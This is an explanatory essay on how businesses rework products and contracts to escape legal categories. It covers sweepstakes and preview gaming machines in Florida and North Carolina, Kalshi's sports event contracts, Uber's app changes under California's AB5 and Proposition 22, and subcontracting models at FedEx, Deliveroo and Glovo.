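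Version 67 looked like a slot machine, took bills of $1 to $20, and used a random number generator to pick each result from millions of possibilities. But before the play button appeared, and before the player put in any money, a compulsory preview showed exactly what the next game would pay. A player who disliked the result could walk away or preview another game or bet size. The companies argued that someone who knows the result in advance is not taking a chance.

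A player would pay a dollar for a game they knew they would lose only because the machine then drew a new result and let them preview the next game. Suppose the machine pays $5 on one game in six. Someone who keeps playing $1 games spends $600 over 600 games and collects about $500, the same as on an ordinary slot machine with those odds. The difference is that each dollar is a bet on the next game instead of the current one.

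The design let a careful player go from bar to bar, pay only when a machine was showing a win, and never lose. The trial judge at first ruled for the companies, then changed the ruling on rehearing.

The appeals court agreed with the second ruling. Florida's definition covers a machine that can pay out because of "any element of chance or any other outcome unpredictable by the user". The court found chance in the random number generator and the preset ratio of wins to losses, neither of which the player could affect. It also found an unpredictable outcome, because nobody could predict a result before the machine generated it, or know the second game's result while playing the first. It said the companies had wrongly defined the game as the lights and sounds that came after the player pressed the button.

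The Florida court and the Pennsylvania trial judge both judged the machine rather than the people using it, but they reached opposite results. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the test. Pennsylvania's judge asked whether chance outweighed skill, and a feature that let a perfect player win was enough to show that it didn't. In Florida, any chance at all was enough to meet the legal definition. Florida also applied a rebuttable presumption against machines that display games of chance as part of a scheme with payment and prizes, so the companies had to show that chance was absent. Pace-O-Matic's Florida affiliate filed a brief supporting the companies.

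### North Carolina's sequence of laws and machines

North Carolina banned slot machines in 1937, but by the 1990s video poker machines had spread through its gas stations and convenience stores. When South Carolina banned video poker machines in 1999, North Carolina legislators worried that those machines would move into their state. The UNC School of Government's *2025 Video Sweepstakes Update* (2025) describes what happened next.

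| Year | What the law banned | What operators did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | New video gaming machines | Kept the existing machines, which the law allowed |
| 2006 | All video gaming machines | Offered games run from a server and argued that these were neither slot machines nor video gaming machines |
| 2008 | Certain "server-based electronic game promotions" | Changed the machines or software again, and sold phone time, internet time or gift certificates with free sweepstakes entries |
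| 2010 | Sweepstakes run through an "entertaining display" | Went to court, then added skill features |

The 2008 legislators had more or less copied the manufacturers' description of their systems from the court cases. The manufacturers could easily make that description outdated by changing the systems and describing them differently.

Internet sweepstakes cafés came next. A customer bought a product such as prepaid phone time, received sweepstakes entries with it, and took them to a terminal. The result was already set when the customer sat down. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ban on “Entertaining Displays” of Sweepstakes Results Violates the First Amendment* (2012), the customer could reveal the result instantly or watch a game-like display. Winners collected their money on the spot, and the phone time often went unused.

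North Carolina legislators responded in 2010 with a law regulating the display, which covered any visual information that took the form of real or simulated game play during the entry or the prize reveal. They also said they wanted to stop avoidance by "any subterfuge", according to Campbell Law Observer's *Video Sweepstakes Try to Stay Ahead of the North Carolina Legislature*.

Operators then argued that the law restricted speech, since it limited how they could tell customers whether they had won. An appeals court agreed in March 2012. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in December in *Hest Technologies v. State*, holding that the law mainly regulated conduct. The court quoted its own observation from a 1915 opinion that as soon as courts define a lottery, "ingenuity is at work to evolve some scheme of evasion".

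The ban's weak point was its list of forbidden displays. The list named video poker, bingo and other games, and ended with any other video game "not dependent on skill or dexterity". That phrase was probably meant as a catch-all, but it gave operators a new feature to add. At least six variants reached the appeals courts after 2010:

- One operator showed customers the result before the game as well as after it, much like Florida's preview.
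- Gift Surplus, which sold gift certificates to an online store, stopped the reels one symbol short of a match and had the player "nudge" the last symbol into place.
- After that version lost in 2015, Gift Surplus made players nudge two symbols and offered a few cents on turns that had paid nothing.
- Crazie Overstock made players stop a simulated stopwatch near a set time before they could collect.
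- Another company offered a game in which players aimed at fish.
- No Limit Games offered losers a second chance through a memory game resembling Simon, which returned their entries if they completed 14 rounds.

The legislature changed the law four times in ten years, counting from the 2000 act. Operators changed the machines at least eight times, twice before the 2010 law and six times after it. According to the UNC post, operators ultimately lost at least nine times in a row, though they sometimes won in the lower courts.

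In 2019 the state's appeals court tried to close the gap by ruling that a game-like display was illegal whether or not the game took skill. The Supreme Court of North Carolina rejected that reading in *Gift Surplus, LLC v. State ex rel. Cooper* (2022). Because every game the law listed was a game of chance and the list's closing phrase mentioned skill, the justices concluded that the law covered only games in which chance predominates. Gift Surplus lost anyway, because nudging two symbols takes hardly more skill than nudging one. Later designs could still use the exception for games in which skill predominates.

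In No Limit Games (2024), a North Carolina appeals court assessed a skill feature like Pennsylvania's by looking at how people actually did on it. The court found that most completed fewer than seven rounds of the memory game and called it an "impossible task". Pennsylvania's trial judge had declined to consider this kind of evidence. One North Carolina judge dissented and would have found that skill predominated.

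The company took the case to the state Supreme Court, where the state's lawyers conceded that some chance is allowed. They described a game that would comply, in which winning takes skill and a winner receives $1, $2 or $3 at random. Justice Richard Dietz asked why the state was "creating a bunch of new opportunities for these businesses". The question was fair, because the example comes close to telling companies how to design a legal game. The state answered that it had to work within the statute, and that unskilled players have less reason to keep playing a game they never win.

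Dietz also suggested a better way to tell a promotion from a casino, which is to ask whether customers want the product. Nobody buys cases of Coke just to look under the caps, he said, but a sweepstakes player may have no interest in the product. Some evidence of this came from the Gift Surplus trial. A sheriff's officer had searched the trash at one location and found more than $10,000 in unused receipts for store credit.

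### Event contracts and the choice of regulator

An *event contract* pays a fixed sum if a stated thing happens. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Someone who buys one on a football team risks 60 cents to gain 40, as they would with a bookmaker offering the same odds. But the contract trades on an exchange, so the buyer can usually sell it before the game ends.

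The New York company Kalshi listed its first sports contract in January 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Schuler*. Sports now typically account for at least 80% of weekly trading on platforms like Kalshi (Michigan Public, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026).

Kalshi registered its exchange with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, and argued that its contracts are *swaps*, a type of derivative that only the CFTC oversees when traded on a registered exchange. This argument does not require Kalshi to deny that its customers pay money for an uncertain prize. Under President Trump, the CFTC agrees with Kalshi. If they are right, state licensing rules and age limits would not apply. Kalshi would still have the duties of a registered exchange,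 but it could operate nationally under a regulator that wants it to exist.

The states reply that a sports bet is still a sports bet, and that Congress would have been explicit if it had meant to take gambling away from them. Federal appeals courts disagree with one another:

- In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi by 2–1 and upheld a preliminary order against New Jersey. As Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* (2026) explains, it found only that Kalshi was likely to succeed.
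- In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada. It accepted that a broad reading of "swap" could cover the contracts, according to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, but considered them sports bets in substance, because swaps have traditionally been tools for hedging risk.
- On November 17 the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Maryland. Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, counted one other appeals court against Kalshi besides the Ninth, which makes the score three to one.

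The states' argument is less settled than the score suggests. The two Maryland judges in the majority reached their result on different grounds, and Kalshi said this showed that its opponents had no coherent theory.

The Ninth Circuit also worried that if a bet on a game is a swap, as Kalshi argued, then ordinary bets at a licensed sportsbook might be illegal swaps traded off an exchange, as Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* (2026) explains. Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026) reports that the CFTC addressed this in October with a rule that removed licensed sportsbooks from the definition, while a second rule, still a proposal, would write event contracts into it. This solves the practical problem, but it means the same 60-cent stake on the same team can be a swap or a bet depending on who sells it.

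On December 4 the CFTC also approved a final rule on event contracts, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The agency had proposed defining "gaming" to include sports contracts and reviewing those contracts against the public interest. The definition matters because the Ninth Circuit had found that the existing rules expressly prohibited gaming contracts. An exchange can list a contract by certifying that it follows the rules, but the court held that certification could not override the prohibition, as Freshfields explains.

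New Jersey asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case in September, and 39 states and the National Football League supported it, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). Three petitions were pending by early November. In October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The next day, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). Kalshi now accepts that the appeals courts are split but wants the justices to wait for the CFTC's new rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026). Waiting benefits Kalshi because the CFTC supports its position.

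### Bans that ended a practice and bans that moved it

North Carolina's 2006 and 2008 laws described equipment, so operators switched to different equipment. Florida's definition described what happens to the customer, who pays, cannot predict the outcome, and may receive something of value. Operators could not escape it by changing when the customer sees the outcome or, since 2013, by adding skill. North Carolina's 2010 law described the customer's experience well enough that the state kept winning in the end, but its exception for skill let operators keep trying new versions.

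The state's eventual court victory was also of limited use. Gift Surplus kiosks began appearing in 2013, and the state Supreme Court's last ruling against them came in 2022, after trial judges had twice ruled for the companies. An operator that expects to lose may still profit if the revenue arrives now and the penalty arrives years later. North Carolina prosecutors brought only 59 charges under the sweepstakes law in 2023, up from 32 two years earlier, and their willingness to bring these cases varied from place to place.

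New York's ban relies less on beating operators in court because it also prohibits payment processors and geolocation providers from supporting the sites, according to The Independent's *New York bans sweepstakes casinos with other states set to follow*. The law firm Venable (2026) found that similar laws cover game suppliers, platform providers and media affiliates. A payment processor probably earns a small share of its income from sweepstakes casinos, so even a modest risk of a penalty gives it good reason to drop them. A casino without a processor can't take money, whatever a court eventually decides about its coins.

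A state's ban applies only within its borders. Sweepstakes operators that New York drove out can still serve customers in states without a ban, much as North Carolina feared that South Carolina's poker machines would move north. Event contracts are even harder for a state to control, because careful drafting can't save a gambling statute if federal law displaces it.

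## Changing the app and the contract to keep workers self-employed

California's main employment test requires a firm to prove three conditions before it can treat a worker as self-employed, and failing any one makes the worker an employee. A gambling operator, by contrast, can avoid the gambling category by removing any one of three elements. Uber rebuilt its Californian app in the winter of 2019–20 to help it pass the employment test. Judges found that the new features did not help Uber meet the most important condition, but voters then exempted the company from the test. Within seven months of the vote, Uber had withdrawn or restricted several of the features.

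### What employee status costs a firm

California employers must pay payroll taxes, fund unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, and follow rules on minimum wages, overtime, breaks and sick leave. A firm that hires a contractor has almost none of these duties, as the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020) explains. Employers must also reimburse workers' job expenses, according to SHRM's *Uber, Lyft Ordered to Classify California Drivers as Employees*. That duty is unusually expensive for a ride-hailing company because its drivers supply the cars and the gas.

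Industry estimates put the possible effect on Californian fares at up to 30%, as Chapman (2020) reported in *California Labor Law Pushes Uber to Change Fare Structure and App Features*. Uber also warned that if its drivers were employees, it would have only 260,000 full-time driving jobs in the country, and 926,000 drivers would lose their work. Uber produced these job figures while campaigning to change the law, but they give some idea of how much it thought was at stake.

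### The control test and the ABC test

Californian courts long relied on a *control test* from the 1989 case *Borello*. Judges mainly consider whether the firm has the right to control how the worker does the job, then weigh other factors. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2020) describes the test as "highly fact-bound", with factors that vary in importance from case to case. A firm can therefore strengthen its case by letting workers choose their own hours, even if it changes nothing else.

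The *ABC test* begins with a rebuttable presumption that the worker is an employee. The firm has to prove all of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the firm's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the firm's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Judges can consider the conditions in any order and stop at the first one that isn't met. To illustrate condition B, they usually compare a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop with a cake decorator who works regularly for a bakery. The plumber's work is outside the shop's business, but the decorator's work is part of the bakery's, which makes the decorator an employee however much freedom the bakery allows.

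The California Supreme Court adopted this test for the state's wage rules in 2018, in *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*. Dynamex, a package delivery company, treated its drivers as employees until 2004, then reclassified them as contractors to save money. The drivers used their own vehicles, chose their routes and schedules, could refuse deliveries and could work for rivals, all of which would have helped the company under the control test. The court was deciding only whether the drivers could sue as a group, so it did not settle their status, but it noted that Dynamex's entire business was delivery.

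In 2019 the legislature wrote the test into statute in Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which took effect in January 2020. AB5 extended the test from wage rules to the rest of the Labor Code and to unemployment insurance. It also let the attorney general and some city attorneys ask for injunctions against firms that misclassify workers. This power mattered because Uber's drivers had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. The companies argued that these agreements limited the state's claims too, but the California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases*.

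### Project Luigi

Uber responded to condition B largely through its contract, which copied the condition almost word for word. The contract described the company and each driver as separate businesses, each of which "provides a service outside the usual course of business of the other". Recode's *Uber's baffling claim its drivers aren't core to its business, explained* explains the theory behind the clause, which is that Uber runs digital marketplaces and its drivers use them. According to Quartz, Tony West, the company's chief legal officer, argued that Uber could still pass the test even though it was hard.

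Uber also changed its app. The Washington Post reported in January 2020 that the company had an internal plan to revise it, called "Project Luigi" (PYMNTS, *Uber Said To Launch Secret App For CA Drivers To Skirt AB5*). The work had begun in October (Salon, 2020). *Uber Switching From Upfront To Estimated Pricing In California* (CBS News, 2020) includes a message in which the Post's reporter called the project an effort to beat the ABC test. Uber's spokesman said that the drivers were already correctly classified and that the changes would strengthen their independence.

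Uber announced one set of changes in December 2019 and another in January 2020, according to Quartz. Later in January, it began testing driver-set fares at three airports. The table lists the main changes alongside the conditions they could help meet.

| Change | What it did | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trip details first | Drivers saw the destination and likely pay before accepting | A (control) |
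| No penalty for refusals | Drivers could turn down trips freely | A |
| Price ranges | Riders saw an estimate, and actual time and distance set the final fare | A and C (own trade), weakly |
| Commission cap | Uber took 25% of a standard fare and 28% of larger or premium rides | C, weakly |
| Favorite drivers | Riders could offer scheduled trips to drivers they had rated highly | C |
| Driver-set fares | Drivers could raise the fare in 10% steps, up to five times the normal rate | A and C |
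| Drive Pass | Drivers could buy a week's supply of trip requests and pay no further fee on those rides | C |

The courts discussed only driver-set fares, Drive Pass and Uber's handling of payments, so the other matches in the table are inferred from what each condition requires. None of the changes in the table helps Uber meet condition B, although some of the pricing changes look like attempts to do so. Since 2016, Uber had quoted riders a fixed price, paid drivers separately for time and distance, and kept the difference or absorbed the loss. That looks like a company buying labor and selling rides. With a capped commission, the driver's pay came out of the rider's fare and Uber took a percentage, which is closer to what an agent does.

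Uber made a similar change to Quests, its promotions for drivers, by replacing the bonus for completing one with a discount on its commission. The money might be the same, but a discount looks like something a business gives a customer rather than something an employer pays a worker.

Redesigning the app probably cost Uber little, because it was partly restoring an older version. Quartz observed that the early app had both price estimates and surge multipliers, which multiply fares at busy times. Uber told riders that the changes were "due to a new state law" and withdrew some of their rewards, including price protection on regular routes.

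In the airport test, Uber matched riders with the lowest fare first, according to Michigan Public (2020), so a driver who asked for more could expect to wait longer. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* described the test as an effort to support Uber's argument that drivers were independent. By July 2020 Uber had extended the features to all of California, according to Vice's *Uber Gave Its 'Independent' Drivers Some Freedom*.

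### Why the redesign did not persuade the courts

In May 2020 California's attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued Uber and Lyft for misclassifying their drivers. On August 10, Judge Ethan Schulman granted a preliminary injunction after considering only condition B. He wrote that the drivers' work was plainly part of the companies' business. He found Uber's opposing argument circular because Uber counted only its technology staff as employees and then reasoned that anyone else must be outside its business. By that reasoning, any company that relied heavily on software could strip most of its workers of employment rights.

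In a footnote, Schulman accepted that the redesign might have some bearing on conditions A and C, but said that it did not affect condition B at all.

The appeals court agreed in October. Uber argued that the statute did not apply to it because drivers set their own fares, could use Drive Pass and had their money held in a separate bank account. The judges replied that Uber still set the limits on fares. They said that Drive Pass gave drivers only a limited number of trip requests, including any they rejected, and that Uber had not shown that any driver relied on it exclusively. The state's lawyers argued that Drive Pass weakened Uber's case, since drivers who had already paid for their requests had a reason to accept every one.

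The cases the companies cited suggest what would have satisfied condition B. A New Jersey firm rented out hot dog carts and did not employ the vendors. An Illinois company leased taxi licenses for a flat fee and took no interest in how the cabs operated. In a California case, Shell owned gas stations and fuel but left other companies to run the stations. By contrast, a San Francisco taxi company that charged drivers a flat rent per shift was still their employer, even under older law, because it advertised for riders and dispatched calls.

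To meet condition B, Uber would probably have had to stop finding riders, matching them with drivers and taking a share of each fare. It could give drivers more freedom by changing some software, but meeting condition B would have meant giving up its business. The condition is hard to design around because it depends on what the firm sells.

Uber also argued in a federal lawsuit that AB5 unconstitutionally targeted companies like itself, while arguing in state court that AB5 did not apply to it. When the appeals judges raised this tension, Uber's lawyer suggested that the legislature may have "targeted and missed".

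Both rulings were preliminary findings that the state would probably win, and no trial had settled the drivers' status. The appeals court had little doubt that legislators meant the test to cover Uber and Lyft, but it declined to call the companies' argument frivolous. The injunction never forced Uber to reclassify anyone, because the court had delayed it until after the November election.

### Proposition 22

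Uber, Lyft and other app companies had drafted a ballot measure to exempt themselves. They spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a national record for a ballot measure, according to Hiltzik (2021), in *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers to win their support*. It passed with 58.6% of the vote. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7451* (2020), an app-based driver is a contractor if the company does none of the following:

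- set the driver's dates, times or minimum hours
- make accepting any specific request a condition of access to the app
- stop the driver from working for rival apps, except while engaged on a trip
- stop the driver from doing other lawful work

These conditions closely match what Uber already allowed. Uber presented evidence in the state's lawsuit that drivers chose their own hours, could decline requests and could use other apps. The law does not mention the price of a ride, Uber's commission or what drivers know about a trip before they accept it. Under the law, a driver's status also does not depend on whether driving is part of the company's business.

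In return, the companies had to provide some benefits, including accident insurance, a health care subsidy for drivers who work enough hours, and guaranteed minimum pay. The guarantee is 120% of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, but it covers only the time from accepting a trip to completing it.

A hypothetical driver in 2021 is logged in for 40 hours a week, active for 25 of them, and drives 400 miles on trips, in a city where the minimum wage is $14. The guarantee comes to $540. At the federal tax authority's standard rate of 56 cents a mile, the car costs $224 to run, which leaves $316, or $7.90 per hour logged in. An employee paid the minimum wage for all 40 hours and reimbursed for mileage would keep $560. Drivers often earn more than the guarantee, and a court might not count every waiting hour as work, but the example shows why the companies cared so much about how drivers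 were classified.

Proposition 22 is also hard to change. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house, and only if the amendment furthers its purposes. Under the measure, changing the contractor rule does not further those purposes, so it requires another public vote. Drivers and a union argued that this conflicted with the legislature's constitutional power over workers' compensation. A trial judge agreed and struck down the whole measure, but an appeals court reversed most of that ruling.

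In July 2024 the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor rule. Writing for the court in *Castellanos v. State of California*, Liu (2024) reasoned that voters share the legislature's power to make law on workers' compensation. The court left open whether the measure could stop legislators from bringing drivers back into the workers' compensation system. AB 1340, a 2025 act, lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while they remain contractors, and the legislature's summary of the act still describes contractor status as existing law (California Legislature, 2026).

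### Which features outlived the law

On April 8, 2021, five months after the vote, Uber began removing the features. In *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021), Uber told drivers that they could no longer set their own fares. Riders would again see a fixed price before booking, and surge pricing would go back to adding a dollar amount instead of multiplying the fare.

Uber also ended its fixed 25% commission on standard rides. It would now keep whatever was left of the rider's payment after paying the driver for time and distance. In Uber's example, the driver on a $19.10 trip would still earn $14.33, as before. The example did not include a higher rider price. If a rider accepted a quote of $25 for the same trip, the driver would still get $14.33, and Uber would keep $10.67, or 43%.

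In May, Uber began showing the fare, destination and distance only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Proposition 22 does not allow Uber to cut drivers off for refusing a particular request, but none of its four conditions prevents Uber from hiding the destination. Drivers could still refuse a trip, but those who refused too many lost the information they needed to choose well.

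Uber had business reasons for these changes. It reported that when a driver raised the fare, 80% of riders declined the trip and did not request another Uber ride. Rider cancellations had more than doubled over the year, and pickups were taking 56% longer. A third of Californian drivers were refusing more than 80% of requests, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*.

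A driver shortage probably caused some of the slower pickups. Uber's chief executive said in May 2021 that driver supply had not kept up with demand anywhere in the country as the pandemic eased, while the redesign applied only to California. The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021) linked the changes to that shortage, as a way to get drivers to accept more rides, including low-paying ones.

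Even if Uber's reasons were sincere, the features mostly fail the test of whether a firm would keep them without the law. Uber reported that they were reducing bookings, but kept them until the election and withdrew them once contractor status no longer depended on them. The timing does not show whether the features were meant for courts or voters, because both stopped being a reason to keep them at about the same time. Veena Dubal, a labor law professor who has criticized the companies, told Hiltzik that Uber introduced the features to win drivers' support for Proposition 22.

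The features helped drivers while they lasted. A driver waiting at an airport could tell whether a three-hour wait would lead to a three-minute ride or a forty-minute one, whereas Ford's temporary rear seats were never useful to passengers. Uber's changes gave drivers some real independence but not the wages, insurance and sick pay that AB5 was meant to secure.

### What the strict test cost other workers

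Under condition B, many people who really are freelancers count as employees, because firms often hire freelancers to do the work the firm sells. A band's guest drummer and a magazine's occasional writer both work within the usual course of the business. AB5's drafters dealt with this by writing exemptions. The appeals court lists nine sections of them, covering groups such as musicians, insurance brokers, construction subcontractors, commercial fishers and newspaper distributors.

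If a firm proves that it meets an exemption's conditions, the older control test applies, and the worker may still count as an employee. For contracts between businesses, the conditions include that the contractor can negotiate rates, set hours, advertise and work for other clients, according to CalChamber's *Independent Contractor*. A firm could meet most of these by changing its contracts, so the exemptions allow some of the redesigns that condition B rules out. Uber also claimed the business-to-business exemption, and Schulman called the argument "risible".

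One of the original exemptions covered freelance writers only if they sent a publication no more than 35 pieces a year, fewer than many regular columnists wrote. In December 2019 the publisher Vox Media said it would end its contracts with about 200 freelancers in California who wrote for its sports site. The legislature dropped the limit the following September.

The best-known study of the law's wider effects comes from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that favors free markets. In *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (2024), Liya Palagashvili and colleagues used federal household survey data to compare employment in California and other states before and after AB5. They estimated that in affected occupations, self-employment fell by 10.5% and overall employment by 4.4%. If firms had simply turned contractors into employees, overall employment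 would not have fallen.

The comparison is reasonable, but AB5 took effect about ten weeks before the pandemic closed much of California. The state's restrictions were stricter and longer than those in many other states, and they hit performers and personal services hard. The effects of the law and the pandemic are difficult to separate, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. The study also provides little evidence about ride-hailing, since Uber never reclassified its drivers under AB5.

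### A written contract and a right to send a substitute

British law has a status between employee and contractor. A *worker* is entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday but has no protection against unfair dismissal. To qualify, a person must have agreed to do the work personally for someone who is not simply their client or customer.

In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), Uber argued that its drivers contracted directly with passengers and that its London company was only their booking agent, as its written terms stated. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Leggatt explained that the drivers were claiming rights created by legislation, not by contract. Parliament meant those rights to protect people with little power over their terms of work, so it would make no sense to start with terms the company had written itself. The legislation also voids any agreement to give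 up its protections.

The court then considered how the work was done. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalized drivers who refused too many trips, used ratings to manage them, and kept contact between drivers and passengers to a minimum. In California, Uber's Project Luigi changed at least the fares and the penalties for refusing trips. The same changes might have helped Uber more in London, where the court weighed control, than in San Francisco, where condition B alone decided the case.

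Deliveroo, a food delivery company, had more success with its contract. In 2016 a union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee to bargain for Deliveroo riders in the London districts of Camden and Kentish Town. In May 2017, shortly before the committee's hearing, Deliveroo gave the riders a new contract that let them send almost anyone else to make a delivery in their place without asking first.

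The committee was suspicious of the timing but examined whether the right to send a substitute was real. It found that Deliveroo did not police the use of substitutes, and that a few riders did use them, including one who kept a share of the substitute's pay. Most riders had no reason to, because they could decline a job or log off. The committee still concluded that riders were not workers, because they could hand over a job and so had not agreed to do it personally. The union could continue only with an argument based on the human right to form and join trade unions. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in November 2023, also relying heavily on the right to send a substitute.

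The two decisions can be reconciled. In both, the judges considered what happened in practice as well as what the contract provided. Uber's drivers had to do their own driving, whereas Deliveroo's riders could send someone else. Most riders ignored this right, but it still decided their legal category, just as an option that most players ignored did in Pennsylvania's "Follow Me" game. Personal service is an essential part of the British definition, so removing that requirement was enough to put the riders outside it.

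The substitution clause later caused problems. Ministers complained that people without permission to work in Britain were making deliveries on other riders' accounts, and in 2024 Deliveroo began requiring substitutes to register and prove their right to work. A company that does not care who makes its deliveries has a strong case that it is not hiring anyone in particular, but it cannot easily vouch for the people it sends to customers' homes.

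### Definitions that change with the government

To decide whether the federal minimum wage covers a worker, American courts look at the *economic reality* of the relationship, meaning whether the worker depends on the firm or is in business for themselves. The Labor Department's guidance has changed with each administration. Just before President Trump left office in January 2021, the department issued a rule that gave most weight to two factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The Biden administration revoked the rule in May 2021, but a federal judge in Texas restored it the next year. A 2024 rule returned to six factors with no fixed weights. In May 2025 the department, again under Trump, told its investigators to stop applying that rule and began replacing it.

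The 2021 version would have favored changes like Uber's, because letting drivers set fares and refuse trips bears on both of its main factors. But a firm that redesigns its app to fit one administration's rule may benefit for only a few years. Proposition 22 cost far more to obtain, but its amendment rules should make it last much longer.

New Zealand's courts, like Britain's, look beyond the contract. The Employment Relations Act requires them to determine the real nature of the relationship and not to treat the parties' own description as decisive. The Employment Court ruled in 2022 that four Uber drivers were employees. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2024, and the Supreme Court dismissed Uber's final appeal in November 2025.

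By then the government had introduced a bill to let firms rely on a checklist instead. Under the original version, a person was not an employee if a written agreement called them a contractor, they could work for others, they could turn down extra work without losing the contract, and they had a chance to get advice before signing. They also had to be free either to choose when to work or to subcontract the job. Uber's drivers already chose when to log in, so the company could meet much of the list by editing its contract.

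## Placing another firm between the product and the legal duty

In California, Uber argued that its drivers had no employer. A firm can instead accept that the legal duties apply and arrange for another business to owe them. This changes only one of the four parts of a category rule, the party that owes the duties. The same trucks still deliver the same parcels, and the same AI system still ranks the same job applicants.

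### FedEx Ground's service providers

FedEx Ground, FedEx's parcel delivery arm, used to sign up drivers individually as independent contractors. The drivers wore FedEx uniforms, drove trucks that met its specifications and delivered the packages it assigned. In *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package System, Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the California drivers were employees. A concurring opinion said the decision "substantially unravels FedEx's business model", according to the American Association for Justice's *FedEx Drivers Improperly Classified as Independent Contractors* (2014). The National Law Review's *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package Sys., Inc* puts the number of full-time drivers in California at about 2,300 between 2000 and 2007, and notes that similar lawsuits began in about 40 states. FedEx later settled the California case for $228 million, or roughly $99,000 per driver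 before legal fees.

By then the company had already changed the model. According to its statement on the ruling, *Federal Court Issues Decision in Appeal of Three Contractor Cases*, FedEx Ground had contracted since 2011 only with incorporated businesses, which treat their drivers as their own employees. When the ruling came out, FedEx announced a new form of agreement for these "independent service providers" in California, Oregon, Washington and Nevada. It attributed the changes to legal and regulatory developments in several states, so the risk of losing in court seems to have influenced FedEx before it lost.

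The new arrangement did more for drivers than classifying them as contractors, because an employer now had to pay their overtime and payroll taxes. But that employer was usually small. In 2014 FedEx Ground had more than 8,200 service providers in the United States and Canada, which employed about 32,500 people, or about four each. Their average revenue was a little under $450,000 a year, which had to cover wages, trucks and fuel. An underpaid driver's most obvious claim was against a company with a few vans, even though FedEx still decided what it would pay that company for each delivery. FedEx (2026) reported that at the end of May it was still using service providers, about 5,300 of them, for some of its long-distance trucking and its local pickup and delivery.

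### Joint-employer rules

The usual legal response is to hold both firms responsible. Under *joint-employer* rules, a company that shares enough control over another firm's workers also counts as their employer, and the intermediary remains liable. Disputes center on how much control is enough.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American workers' right to unionize, has repeatedly changed its test for when a company jointly employs another firm's workers. In 2015 it decided that indirect control, or a right to control that the company never used, could be enough. A 2020 rule required direct and immediate control. The Board tried to return to the broader test in 2023, but a federal judge in Texas struck down that rule in March 2024 before it took effect, which left the 2020 test in place. Under that test, a company has a good defense if it leaves hiring, pay and schedules to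 the intermediary and specifies only the results it wants.

McDonald's won on similar grounds under California wage law in 2019. Workers at restaurants run by a franchisee, an independent business operating under the McDonald's brand, said they had lost overtime pay, partly because of how timekeeping software supplied by McDonald's assigned their hours. The Ninth Circuit, which had ruled against FedEx, held that McDonald's was not their employer because it controlled the quality of the brand but not the workers' wages, hours or daily conditions. McDonald's was therefore not liable as an employer for the underpayment, even if its software had contributed to it.

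California's ABC test does little to fill this gap, because these workers were already another firm's employees. In the Shell gas station case that Uber cited, the appeals court doubted that the test was meant for joint-employer disputes. A firm that would fail condition B if it hired contractors directly may be much less likely to count as the workers' employer if it hires a company that has employees.

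### Spain's rider law and Glovo

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that a courier for Glovo, a delivery app based in Barcelona, was an employee. The government then issued a decree, usually called the rider law, that took effect on August 12, 2021. It presumes that delivery couriers are employees when a company manages them through a digital platform, including by algorithm.

Deliveroo left the country. Uber Eats used FedEx's method and subcontracted deliveries to logistics companies that employed the couriers. Glovo hired some couriers but kept most of them self-employed, after changing its app so that they could log in whenever they liked and adjust their own fees, which was roughly the method Uber had tried in California.

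The subcontracted fleets complied with the presumption of employment, since every courier had an employer. Under older Spanish rules, a company that subcontracts part of its own core activity shares liability for the subcontractor's unpaid wages and social security contributions. If the subcontractor merely lends out staff without really organizing their work, the loan is illegal, and the worker can choose to join the client's permanent staff. This remedy is stronger than those most joint-employer rules offer, but a courier has to win it in court by showing who actually ran the work, which is hard when the fleet signs the contracts and the app assigns the orders.

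Competition put the fleets under more pressure than litigation did. Uber Eats complained that Glovo was undercutting it by continuing to use self-employed couriers, and in 2022 Uber Eats went back to using them too. Labor inspectors fined Glovo €79 million in September 2022 and €57 million in January 2023. Spain also changed its criminal code so that managers can go to prison for hiring employees under sham contracts or keeping them on such contracts after an official order.

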